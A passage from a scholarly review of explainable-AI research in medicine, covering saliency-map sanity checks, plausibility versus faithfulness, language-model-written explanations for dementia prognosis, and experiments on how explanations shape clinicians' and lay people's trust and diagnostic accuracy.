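Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed testing heat maps by replacing a trained network's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, with random ones. They worked backwards layer by layer from the output and drew a new heat map of the same image at each step. If the map stays the same even when all the weights are random, it cannot depend on anything the network learned.

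Two popular methods, Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM, failed. Their maps hardly changed and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in any picture without using a trained model. Such a map can look convincing because outlines often coincide with the object of interest. GradCAM passed, as did the plain gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the model's output.

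In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels before training. The networks memorised more than 95% of the training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the network had learned nothing general about digits. Similarly, if a heat map of a CT scan stayed the same after the model was retrained on randomly reassigned diagnoses, the map would not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

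A faithful map should change under these tests, but a map that changes is not necessarily faithful, as Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) note in their review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. Binder and colleagues demonstrate this with a map of random noise, which explains nothing but gets an excellent score because it is completely different every time.

They also found that the randomisation test can contradict the removal test. Guided Backprop scored poorly when they randomised the network, but clearly beat several gradient methods when they hid parts of the image. One reason is that the early layers keep their learned weights while the later ones become random, so some similarity between the maps from before and after randomisation is correct. If the early layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, for example, a faithful map should leave the lake unhighlighted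 both times.

The result of the randomisation test also depends on the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, created images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. The plain gradient and Guided Backprop both passed the test on these images. Failing the test can therefore be a reason to doubt a method, but the test is a poor way to rank methods.

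Images like these are useful because researchers know which object the model should use. Nauta and colleagues describe a similar check, in which researchers apply an explanation method to a model simple enough to read directly, such as a small decision tree. A method that passes this check may still fail on a large network trained on hospital data. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest asking how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or type of case, since no method is likely to be faithful everywhere.

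### The case against plausibility as a yardstick

Researchers still often use plausibility to judge explanation methods. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers introducing such methods from 2014 to 2020. A third offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples. Of the 181 that measured quality with numbers, 68 (37.6%) used plausibility, which Jin and colleagues describe as the most popular of the review's twelve criteria. Only 22% of the 312 papers included a study with users, and fewer than a quarter of those studies involved experts in the field.

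Jin and colleagues argue that selecting explanations for plausibility confuses the explanation with the thing it explains. They compare an explanation method to a telescope, which should show what is there whether or not the observer expected it. An explanation should be judged by how accurately it reflects the model's decision process, which may differ from a doctor's. Selecting for plausibility also discourages explanations that could reveal something new.

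A plausibility score also depends on both the explanation method and the quality of the model. Jin and colleagues compared the same twelve methods on two tasks, grading brain tumours and classifying knee injuries. The heat maps were more plausible for the brain models, which were about 89% accurate, than for the knee models, which were about 70% accurate. A score may be higher simply because the model has learned to use the right part of the image.

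They worry most about plausible explanations of wrong predictions, which they call misleading explanations. Among 16 heat-map methods for the brain tumour task, those with higher average plausibility also produced more misleading explanations. This is partly because every method explained the same models with the same errors, so a method that makes all its maps more plausible will usually make the maps for wrong predictions more plausible too. That still supports the argument, since making every map more plausible doesn't help doctors spot errors. In an earlier study of the two tasks, Jin's group found no significant difference in plausibility between explanations of correct and incorrect predictions.

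The 16 methods also differed in faithfulness. Five with similarly high faithfulness showed the same tendency, but Jin and colleagues say five is too few to test whether the problem persists among faithful explanations. They also prove theorems about when plausibility can help a doctor and a model do better together than either alone.

### When an implausible explanation is useful

Clinicians should still pay attention to an explanation that looks wrong. *Evaluating Explainability* gives the example of a classifier that separates sick from healthy patients by reading patient information in the background of the image. A faithful heat map would highlight that information and score badly against an expert's outline of the tumour. The low score would be a good reason to investigate the model.

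This works only if the explanation is faithful. If it isn't, the strange highlights may come from the explanation method, and the model may be fine. If it is faithful, the next step is to test the pattern itself.

Jin and colleagues accept using plausibility to find biased features or check decisions, but the studies they cite show that current explanation methods do not do this reliably. In one study, where the task was to detect enlarged hearts on chest X-rays containing a known artefact, only two of six explanation methods were highly sensitive to the artefact. In another, by Adebayo and colleagues, explanations identified artefacts only some of the time across five image tasks.

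*Evaluating Explainability* recommends testing explanation methods first for consistency, meaning whether similar images get similar explanations, then for plausibility, then for fidelity, and finally for usefulness to clinicians. This order is meant to rule out poor methods before paying for studies with doctors. Consistency is a sensible place to start because the heat maps in the mammogram tests changed noticeably with the radiation dose and the angle of the image, even though the detector's accuracy stayed stable.

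Checking plausibility before fidelity is reasonable when researchers already know that the model relies on lesions, because a map that highlights something else is then probably wrong. If the model relies on an unfamiliar pattern, developers who check in that order could reject a faithful explanation before testing its fidelity. The framework sets no passing scores, so they could still keep an implausible method and test it further. For unfamiliar patterns, it would be safer to test fidelity first and use plausibility only to decide what to investigate.

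### Testing explanations written by language models

When a language model writes the explanation, the feature importance scores may misrepresent the predictive model, and the text may misrepresent the scores. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) tested for both errors, using models that predict whether a person with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years.

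Many patients lack some of the tests that such a model expects, and the software often substitutes a value such as the average result. Kamalov took 307 people with complete data, hid up to four kinds of test in every combination, and later restored them. Kamalov could then directly check statements such as "a PET scan would not change this assessment" by seeing whether the prediction changed when the scan was added.

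The importance scores were often wrong before any language model was involved. Depending on how the software handled missing results, 12% to 23% of the total importance went to tests the model had never received. When all four tests were missing, the share was 28% to 45%.

Four language models then wrote 51,200 reports under different instructions. Three were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the fourth was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. The open-weight models acknowledged missing tests in 48% of cases without being told which tests were missing, and in 88% when the instructions named them. But their statements about whether a missing test would change the prediction were right only 27% to 41% of the time. Kamalov then added a program that checked these statements against the predictive model and returned the wrong ones for correction. Accuracy rose to 69% for the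 open-weight models and 99.9% for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

The program was much worse at checking whether the text correctly said that a finding raised or lowered the risk. In a sample of 50 reports, 27 contained at least one claim that got the direction wrong or misstated a fact about the patient, and the program flagged none of them. Kamalov therefore used language models as judges, but gave them a narrower task than the judge in *NEURON* had. They compared each claim about direction with the corresponding importance score. The judges found that 86% to 88% of the open-weight models' claims about direction were right, as were at least 99.9% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's.

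Kamalov checked the judges' reliability by comparing their judgments with annotations that a physician had approved. The judgments and annotations agreed on whether a report contained a direction error in 22 of 24 cases. However, another model, Claude Fable 5.1, had written the annotations, and the physician approved all of them without changes. The same model then judged about half of the reports, so some of the agreement may come from comparing its judgments with its own annotations.

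Even a perfect score from these judges would show only that the text matched the importance scores. Some reports said that a PET scan for amyloid, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease, was unlikely to matter because its contribution was small. But these patients had not had the scan, so the contribution came from a value the software had substituted. When Kamalov restored the real results, the prediction changed by at least 10 percentage points in 26% to 43% of cases, depending on how the software had filled in the missing value.

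## Experiments on whether expected explanations win more trust

Nagendran and colleagues guessed that an explanation built on unfamiliar patterns would not persuade clinicians. A fair test would give equally accurate models either expected or unexpected explanations and measure which models clinicians trust. The closest experiment with doctors used fictional models and recorded what the doctors said about them, not how they treated patients. Experiments with law students and lay people address some of the questions it left unanswered.

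### Doctors and students judge invented models

In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) asked 22 doctors and 22 computer science students to imagine that a company or regulator had hired them to decide which image classifiers to recommend. Participants first classified each image themselves. They then saw the area that had supposedly driven the model's prediction and a score for how faithful the explanation was, and chose one of five answers from "recommend" (2 points) to "reject" (−2).

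The researchers drew the highlighted areas in Adobe Illustrator and made up the scores. Each area either covered what an expert would look at or clearly missed it. Each score was either very high, such as 0.95, or very low, such as 0.05. The score stood for the share of slightly altered images on which the simplified model behind the explanation gives about the same output as the full model. Participants first learned how to read the score, then saw all four combinations of area and score. The researchers told them that every model was 97% accurate and that each image came with a different model.

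In the main task, the models had to distinguish lobar pneumonia, which shows up as a white patch on a chest X-ray, from a collapsed lung, which leaves a darker region. The doctors were the experts in this task, and the students were the lay people. Two butterfly tasks served as controls. In one, which involved telling male from female monarchs, the researchers taught the difference only to the students, which reversed the roles. In the other, which involved telling monarchs from viceroys, a similar species, they taught both groups.

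The table shows how much each change raised the average rating on the chest X-rays.

| What changed | Doctors | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Expected area instead of unexpected, with a high score | 1.81 | 0.23 |
| Expected area instead of unexpected, with a low score | 1.11 | 0.00 |
| High score instead of low, with an expected area | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| High score instead of low, with an unexpected area | 0.11 | 0.09 |

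Doctors' ratings depended mainly on whether the model seemed to have relied on the right area. Both effects of the area were statistically significant for doctors, but neither effect of the faithfulness score was. When the area looked wrong, a high faithfulness score raised the rating by only 0.11 points, which suggests that proving an explanation is faithful may do little to persuade doctors of an unfamiliar finding. The averages also imply that doctors rated a model with an expected but unfaithful explanation about one point higher than a model with an unexpected but faithful one.

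Participants' comments fit these results. One doctor considered "whether the model looked at the relevant anatomy". A student used the score for the lungs because "I didn't know whether what it highlighted was correct".

The butterfly tasks suggest that people who know a task judge a model by whether its explanation matches what they expect, and that this knowledge need not come from medical training. After a lesson of a few sentences on telling male from female monarchs by their wings, students rated models 1.50 points higher for an expected area when the score was high, and 1.05 points higher when it was low. The doctors, who had not had that lesson, barely reacted to the area but gave higher ratings for a high score, by 0.45 points with an expected area and 0.80 with an unexpected one. In the task where both groups had had the lesson, both followed the area and largely ignored the score.

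Han and colleagues conclude that lay people base their trust on faithfulness and experts base theirs on fit with what they know. The evidence about lay people is much weaker than the evidence about experts. The two tasks with a lay group included four comparisons of high and low scores. Only one of these, the 0.80, was significant, and neither of the two on chest X-rays was.

They also describe the experts' behaviour as a cognitive bias. This is fair when the score was low. A highlighted area with a score of 0.05 carries almost no information about how the model works, so whether the area looks right should not matter, but it changed doctors' ratings by 1.11 points. When the score was high, doctors had better reason to reject an unexpected area. A classifier that relies on part of the image away from the disease may be using an artefact, and high accuracy does not rule that out, as with the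 COVID-19 detectors. The models were invented, so nobody can tell which of them a careful doctor should have recommended.

The groups were small, and the analysis included experts only if they had classified all four images in a task correctly on their own. Han and colleagues describe the opposite rule for lay people, keeping only those who got all four wrong. Someone guessing would get all four wrong one time in 16, but the reported averages fit lay groups of 20 or more, so Han and colleagues probably applied a looser rule.

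The paper also prints the wrong significance threshold, 0.0001. Correcting for the study's 36 tests gives about 0.0014 (0.05 ÷ 36). Several results marked as significant, including the doctors' 1.11 points (p = 0.00025), pass the correct threshold but would fail the printed one. The same two test statistics, 5.78 and 4.50, also appear both for doctors on X-rays and for one group in the monarch and viceroy task, although the average differences are not the same. One pair may be a copying error.

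These problems do not overturn the main result, because experts in all three tasks showed the same large preference for expected areas. But the experts were rating imaginary models. When the researchers asked whether medicine should prefer accurate models or interpretable ones, 12 of the 21 doctors who answered said it depends. Some of them added that accuracy matters more where medical knowledge is limited. Unfamiliar patterns would be most useful there, so doctors may be more open to them than their ratings of X-ray models suggest.

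### Dermatologists and a system trained to give their reasons

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger study that used a working system. In it, 116 clinicians tried to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in magnified photographs. The researchers had trained the system on reasons that dermatologists chose from a fixed list, such as grey patterns or thick branched lines. The system diagnoses melanoma when it finds at least two of the melanoma signs on that list.

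The clinicians first diagnosed lesions alone and picked their own reasons from the same list. Later they saw the system's diagnosis, first without its reasons and then with them. Adding the reasons raised their trust in the system's decisions by 17.5% on average. Everyone went through the phases in the same order, so some of the increase may have come from getting used to the system.

Chanda and colleagues then checked whether trust was higher when the system's reasons matched the clinician's. They measured the match as

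overlap = 2 × shared reasons ÷ (clinician's reasons + system's reasons)

If a clinician picked two reasons, the system gave three, and one was on both lists, the overlap would be 2 × 1 ÷ 5 = 0.4. The average overlap between clinician and system was 0.27, almost the same as between two clinicians looking at the same lesion (0.28).

Overlap was only weakly related to trust. When clinician and system agreed on the diagnosis, the correlation between overlap and trust was 0.087 (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one). It was 0.23 when both diagnosed melanoma and −0.1 when both diagnosed a mole. The researchers suspect that the result for moles is due to one reason the system gave, "melanoma simulator", meaning a mole that looks like a melanoma. The system gave this reason often because a single annotator had labelled most of the moles that way, and many clinicians disagreed with it. But if clinicians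 had trusted the system less whenever they rejected its reason, the correlation for moles should also have been positive.

Correlations like these could arise because a textbook melanoma makes clinicians both pick the same reasons as the system and feel more confident in its diagnosis. The researchers have some evidence against this, because the correlation disappeared (−0.05) when they recalculated it with trust scores from the phase in which clinicians had seen no reasons. However, they report this check only for melanomas and moles combined, and the correlation that needs explaining is the one for melanomas.

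Agreement on the diagnosis affected trust far more than agreement on the reasons. Average trust was 7.55 out of 10 when clinicians agreed with the system's diagnosis and 4.8 when they disagreed. Since every reason came from the dermatologists' own list, the study provides little evidence about truly unfamiliar reasons. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up the chance to find patterns that people do not observe. They think this is worth it for melanoma, because doctors can check a familiar reason.

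### Changing the reasons and keeping the model

In the experiment with invented models, participants judged a different model each time. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) used one model and changed only the reasons shown. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a system should use to predict whether the person would flee or commit another crime if released on bail. The students most wanted it to consider earlier time in jail and missed court dates, and to ignore race and gender. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but ignored jail time and missed court dates. It correctly predicted the outcome for 83% of defendants in a test set.

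They also generated three sets of if-then rules, each of which reproduced the model's predictions for 97% to 99% of defendants. Rules can do this without mentioning race because other facts, such as a postcode, may be closely related to it. Forty-one of the students each saw either the model's actual rules or one of the three imitations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. The shares who said yes were:

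- 9.1% of those who saw the actual model;
- 10% of those who saw an imitation with race, gender, jail and missed court dates;
- 70% of those who saw an imitation with none of the four;
- 88% of those who saw an imitation with jail and missed court dates but not race or gender.

Telling the students that the explanations showed only correlations did not prevent this. The last two imitations matched nearly all the model's outputs, but they were unfaithful in the sense used here because they hid what the model used. The study therefore shows how a plausible explanation can lead people to trust a model that similar people would reject if they saw how it works.

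The experiment is less informative about familiarity. The students objected to race and gender because they thought a court should not use them, which is different from not recognising them as predictors. Leaving those out clearly won trust, but the benefit of including something expected is uncertain. Adding the two facts that students wanted to see raised trust from 70% to 88%, a difference of about two people in groups of about ten. Adding them did not raise trust when race and gender were also on the list.

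Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, tested ordinary expectations in a simpler task. They asked 242 lay people online to judge, from age and education alone, whether someone earned more or less than $50,000 a year. A made-up model gave its prediction and highlighted the feature that had supposedly mattered more. Before starting, participants who could see the names of the features said which they thought was more important and whether each tended to raise income. The main analysis used the 70 participants who thought that education mattered more than age and that income rises with both.

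The profiles described people who were either in their twenties with a master's degree or in their late forties with only a middle-school education. The table gives the versions for the younger person, but the agreement figures also include the matching versions for the older person, where the predictions were reversed.

| Prediction | Feature highlighted | Agreement with the prediction |
|---|---|---|
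| Above $50,000 | Education | 90.71% |
| Above $50,000 | Age | 83.57% |
| Below $50,000 | Age | 25.00% |
| Below $50,000 | Education | 22.14% |

The prediction changed along with the explanation, so the drop from 90.71% to 25.00% or 22.14% is not strong evidence that people reject explanations that conflict with their intuitions. Someone who thinks a master's degree brings a high income would reject "below $50,000" without reading the explanation. Chen, Feng and colleagues themselves say that these comparisons cannot show an effect of the explanation.

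The first two rows can be compared directly because only the highlighted feature differs. Agreement was about 7 percentage points lower (p = 0.017) when the explanation for a 24-year-old's predicted high income was their age, which makes little sense as a reason. Each participant judged two profiles of each kind, so this is a difference of 10 decisions out of 140. The last two rows also share a prediction, a low income. Youth makes more sense than a master's degree as a reason for it, but agreement was only about 3 points higher with that explanation.

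People preferred an expected reason, but whether they expected the answer mattered far more. The dermatologists' trust scores are consistent with this. A system that recommends the usual treatment for an unfamiliar reason may therefore meet much less resistance than one that recommends an unfamiliar treatment.

### Having no expectation at all

An explanation can be unfamiliar because it contradicts what people believe, or because they have no beliefs about it. Chen, Feng and colleagues compared these cases by giving 106 of their participants the same profiles with the features renamed "feature A" and "feature B". Agreement with the model was 70.64% in this group, compared with 54.32% among people who saw the real names. People who saw only letters could not tell that half the predictions conflicted with common sense about education and income.

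The researchers call this over-reliance. The model was made up, so its predictions were neither right nor wrong, and the result shows only that people follow advice more when they have nothing to check it against. It suggests that clinicians might resist a finding about blood pressure that contradicts their training, yet accept one about a blood marker they have never heard of. However, none of the participants were clinicians, and a doctor may well ask for evidence before acting on an unknown marker.

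Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, studied a task in which lay people's expectations are useless. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone paid to invent them. Without help they were right 51.1% of the time, about the same as guessing, while a simple model was right 87% of the time. About 80 people tried each version of the system, and each judged 20 reviews.

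When the system highlighted the ten words that counted most in its calculation, people followed its predictions 78.7% of the time. When it highlighted ten words at random, they followed its predictions 73.4% of the time, still significantly more than when it showed the prediction alone. Random highlights explain nothing, so people may be persuaded partly by the mere presence of an explanation. Similarly, people followed the system more when the screen gave its accuracy as about 50% than when it gave no figure, but not when the researchers added that this meant being correct 5 times out of 10.

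Participants followed the model more with real highlights than with random ones, even though the real ones reflected patterns that most people don't know about. In work with these reviews, the word "Chicago" turned out to be a sign of a fake, perhaps because people who invent a stay seldom describe the street or neighbourhood. Unfamiliar patterns with a faithful explanation can therefore persuade lay people to some extent, at least in a task where they have little confidence in their own judgement. However, some of the highlighted words may have become familiar during training, when participants saw three reviews with the correct answers. One participant reported looking for "My's" and "I's" because the fake review in training had contained so many.

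Random highlighting does not always help. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019), people judged whether tweets were offensive, first alone and then with a classifier that was 97%, 76% or 3% accurate. The classifier highlighted the four words that most influenced its decision, four random words, or nothing. Each of the 286 people in the analysis saw only one combination of accuracy and highlighting.

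With the 76% classifier, average trust on a questionnaire was 2.6 out of 5 both with real highlights and with none, but 2.2 with random ones. Most people know which words in a tweet are offensive, so they can see that random highlights make no sense. Participants had no such knowledge about the hotel reviews. Together, the two studies suggest that people need a clear expectation before an explanation can violate it, although the studies also differ in other ways. For example, one asked about trust and the other counted how often people followed the model.

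Accuracy affected trust more than explanations did in the tweet study. Every version of the 97% classifier earned more trust than any version of the 76% one, and the 3% classifier came last whatever it highlighted. People's behaviour also differed from the trust they reported. For the most accurate classifier, stated trust was highest with no highlights, at 3.0 compared with 2.7 for either kind, which on its own would suggest that explanations made people more cautious. Yet people abandoned a correct judgement to follow one of its mistakes in 36% of the possible cases with real highlights, 17% with random highlights and 6% with none. These percentages are unreliable because the classifier made so few mistakes, and Papenmeier and colleagues say the measure needs more testing.

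This experiment cannot separate the effect of familiarity from that of faithfulness, because the random highlights made no sense to readers and were also unrelated to the model. The researchers suggest testing explanations that look meaningful but are unfaithful. The doctors in the chest X-ray experiment gave surprisingly high ratings in that case.

### How people weigh an explanation against what they know

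Ratings show that expectations matter, but they don't show how people use them. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) had 26 people think aloud while they either predicted incomes from census profiles or guessed professions from online biographies. Participants first worked through 16 cases alone and then saw the same cases with a model's predictions. The researchers chose the cases so that the model was wrong in six of them. Most participants had postgraduate degrees and many knew machine learning well, but the tasks needed no special training.

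Participants overrode the model for three reasons. Some already felt sure of a different answer. One of them, who knew something about truck drivers' pay, decided to "ignore the AI prediction" without needing to find fault with the explanation. Others disagreed with part of the explanation, such as a feature they thought had too much weight. Others noticed a sign that the model was unreliable, such as different predictions for similar people of different genders. Participants with no strong view studied the explanation more closely and usually accepted the model's prediction if they found nothing wrong.

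People also adjusted their beliefs to make an explanation fit. One participant was puzzled when the model predicted "professor" for a biography full of medical terms, then realised that the person might be a professor of medicine and accepted the prediction. People can therefore come to accept an unexpected explanation by connecting it to what they know, whether or not that connection reflects what the model did.

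For half the cases, the explanation was a set of feature importance scores. The researchers' counts for these cases give a rough idea of how often judging explanations by intuition goes wrong. In 95 cases, the model was right and so was the participant's original answer. Participants switched to a wrong answer in 6 of them, mainly because they disagreed with something in the explanation. In another 31 cases the model was wrong and the participant had been right, and they gave up the correct answer in 18. The reasons they gave aloud were:

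- in 8 cases, they had little confidence in their own view and deferred to the model;
- in 6 cases, they found the explanation convincing;
- in 4 cases, they disagreed with the explanation but followed the model anyway.

People in this study rarely rejected correct predictions because the explanation looked wrong, and they often accepted incorrect predictions. The last group also shows that people sometimes follow advice even when they dislike its explanation. The numbers are small, and participants were talking to a researcher as they worked, which may have made them think harder than usual.

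For the other half of the cases, participants saw the two most similar people in the training data, with the model's predictions and the true answers. They were right in 71% of cases in both tasks, compared with 61% and 64% when they saw feature importance scores. When participants saw that the model had been wrong about two similar people, they had a reason to doubt it whether or not its reasoning looked familiar.

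Recent work has begun to look at patients and at explanations written by language models. In *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction*, Ngai, Bradbury and Homm (2026) interviewed 15 lay people who had explored a tool that predicts type 2 diabetes while imagining that a sample patient's results were their own. Unclear terms and thin explanations of the model's inputs hindered participants, and the researchers recommend presenting results in familiar forms. The study was not designed to compare expected results with unexpected ones. The researchers also describe an earlier eye-tracking study in which people looked at their personal risk figures and partly remembered them but still relied mainly on what they already believed.

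Prior knowledge may also protect people from a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) found in *When AI Persuades* that such explanations kept trust in wrong answers almost as high as trust in right ones, but older and highly educated people were more sceptical and relied more on their own knowledge. If that holds for clinicians, the reliance on prior knowledge that makes them slow to accept a sound but unfamiliar finding would also help them reject a false one.

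### Which studies isolate familiarity

A study can show that familiarity itself changes trust only if it makes one explanation more expected than another while holding the model's accuracy constant. Three of these experiments do this, in different ways.

| Study | What made explanations more or less expected | What stayed the same | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Whether the highlighted area was the one an expert would check | Stated accuracy of 97% | Doctors and students |
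| Lakkaraju and Bastani | Which facts about a defendant the rules mentioned | The model | Law students |
| Chen, Feng and colleagues | Whether the model highlighted education or age | The prediction, in two pairs of versions | Lay people |

The hotel review study also used a single model, but it compared real highlights with random ones and did not measure which ones people expected. The tweet study did not measure expectations either, although it varied accuracy separately from the highlights. The dermatologist study only correlated trust with how far the reasons happened to overlap. The think-aloud study observed people's expectations without changing them, and the link between scepticism and relying on one's own knowledge comes from comparing groups that may differ in many other ways.

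Only the first experiment in the table involved doctors, and its unexpected explanations pointed to places unrelated to the disease. No study here gave clinicians a faithful explanation of an unfamiliar pattern, along with evidence that the pattern had already been confirmed in new patients, and compared their trust in it with their trust in a textbook explanation.

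## What explanations change in clinicians' decisions

People don't always follow a system's advice as often as what they say about it would suggest, as in the sepsis experiment, so researchers have to check ratings of trust against decisions. An explanation may make people more accurate by leading them to follow right advice more often, or less accurate by leading them to follow wrong advice more often. An average over all cases can hide both effects, so the most informative experiments include some wrong advice and report those cases separately. Most of these experiments concern diagnosis, because researchers can use old cases in which the right answer is known.

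### Written explanations and lay people

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of presenting the same kind of advice, first to the public and then to doctors. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a different title.

In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each looked at 12 photographs of skin and decided whether each showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI system was right about 10 of the 12. All participants saw its prediction and confidence level. Some saw nothing else, while others also saw a heat map, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation. The table shows how each version changed participants' accuracy, in percentage points, compared with their accuracy without AI.

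| Shown with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The versions come in the same order in the first two columns. Whatever made people follow right advice more also made them follow wrong advice more, so the explanations did not help them tell the two apart. Written explanations came out ahead overall only because the system was usually right:

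(10/12 × 13.4) − (2/12 × 21.1) ≈ 7.7

Compared with the bare prediction, a written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the system was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the system was wrong. If those effects stayed the same for a less accurate system, the written explanation would be the better choice only when the system was right more than 58% of the time (6.5 ÷ 11.3). The extra loss from written explanations was statistically significant, though not by much (p = 0.035), and the differences in overall accuracy between the four versions were not significant.

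A separate language model, GPT-4V, wrote these explanations after another model had made the diagnosis. GPT-4V could describe the photograph in the terms doctors use for melanoma, such as asymmetry and irregular borders, so its explanations were almost bound to sound plausible. They did not show what the diagnostic model had relied on. In one case the diagnostic model mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation supported the mistake by pointing out that one half of the mole did not match the other. Xu and colleagues report that GPT-4V rarely invented signs and more often cited textbook signs that were only partly present or hard to see.

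Lay people were also poor judges of the text. Three dermatologists had rated every explanation for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right, among the explanations they rated poorly, written ones raised accuracy 11.7 points more than heat maps did and 9.2 points more than similar images did. People seem to have responded more to the presence of a fluent explanation than to its content. GPT-4V's instructions may have encouraged a confident tone, so more cautious text might have had less influence.

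### The same explanations shown to doctors

In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors had a much harder task. They gave up to three possible diagnoses for skin conditions from photographs, without the patient's history or an examination. On their own, they put the right diagnosis first in 11.5% of cases. The AI was expected to be right in about 9.5 of each doctor's 12 cases, and its advice raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points.

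The bare prediction helped doctors most, raising accuracy by 25.8 points, while written explanations helped least, raising it by 17.7 points. The preprint reports that this 8.1-point difference was not significant (p = 0.268; 95% confidence interval from 20.7 points worse with written explanations to 4.4 points better), though Zewe's article for MIT, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, says that clinicians did best with no explanation. The result gives no reason to think that doctors need a written explanation before they will use good advice, but it is too uncertain to show that explanations hinder them.

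When the AI was wrong, no version significantly changed doctors' accuracy, with estimated effects between 0 and 2.1 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical knowledge protects doctors from bad advice. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, Xu says that experts can check an explanation against what they know, but for someone less experienced "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence".

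That may be true, but accuracy is a weak test of it here, because the accuracy of doctors who are right 11.5% of the time can fall by at most 11.5 percentage points. Accuracy also stays the same when a doctor is misled into replacing one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis. Counting how often doctors adopted the AI's wrong answer would be a better test.

Xu and colleagues tried to account for the difference in difficulty by giving the doctors' task to 320 medical students. They called participants "deferential" if they were right only in cases where the AI was right, and found more of these among the students than among the doctors. This measure has a similar problem. If the AI was wrong in two or three cases, someone with an 11.5% chance of getting each one right would miss them all about 70% to 80% of the time, even without listening to the AI. Some "deferential" participants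 may therefore just have found the task hard. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants had been less accurate before they saw any advice.

Written explanations made doctors' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. Without AI, doctors' confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.08). With written explanations, the correlation was 0.49, and the improvement held even when the AI was wrong. A doctor who knows when to be unsure can ask for a test or a second opinion, but this experiment allowed neither.

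The doctors' resistance also seemed to depend on when they saw the AI's advice. Half the participants gave their own answer first, and the others saw the AI's answer first. Among doctors who received written explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's answer first. Final accuracy was about the same either way.

### Heat maps did not rescue clinicians from biased advice

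A heat map might show clinicians that a model is relying on something irrelevant and lead them to ignore its advice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at each patient's chest X-ray and test results, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

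Each clinician judged two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith describe one biased model in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. It gave anyone aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. About half the clinicians saw heat maps with all six predictions, and the rest saw only the predictions. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

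| Model | Change without heat maps | Change with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, heat maps reduced clinicians' loss of accuracy by 2.3 points, which was not significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The study therefore doesn't rule out a modest benefit, but even a benefit of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about four points less accurate than they were with no AI.

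According to Malcom and Smith, the heat maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, which could have warned clinicians about the model. Jabbour's clinicians seem to have missed this warning, whereas doctors in Han and colleagues' experiment gave much lower ratings to models that seemed to rely on the wrong part of an X-ray. But Han's doctors only had to judge the model, and the researchers had drawn areas that clearly missed the disease. Jabbour's clinicians were trying to diagnose a patient and also had to consider symptoms, blood tests and an X-ray. They could easily have taken highlighted bone for a slightly inaccurate map of the lung behind it.

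Jabbour also says in the university's article that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means before it can help them. An implausible explanation can put doctors off only if they notice that it is implausible. Similarly, doctors shown a heat map of a sound but unfamiliar pattern might neither reject the finding nor learn from it, because they might not realise that the map shows something new.

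### Written explanations compared with heat maps

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) directly compared heat maps with written explanations. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays, and most were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays with an AI system that suggested one finding per image, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. They saw the suggestion alone for 20 images, with a heat map for 20, with a written explanation for 20, and with both for 20.

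All four versions used the same image classifier, but the researchers told participants that they were using four different systems. The written explanations came from a model trained on sentences from real radiology reports, so their language was familiar to the participants.

Participants clearly preferred the text explanations. About 78% ranked the version with text first or second out of four, while the version with heat maps had the worst average rank, slightly below the one with no explanation. Participants also thought the system with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate.

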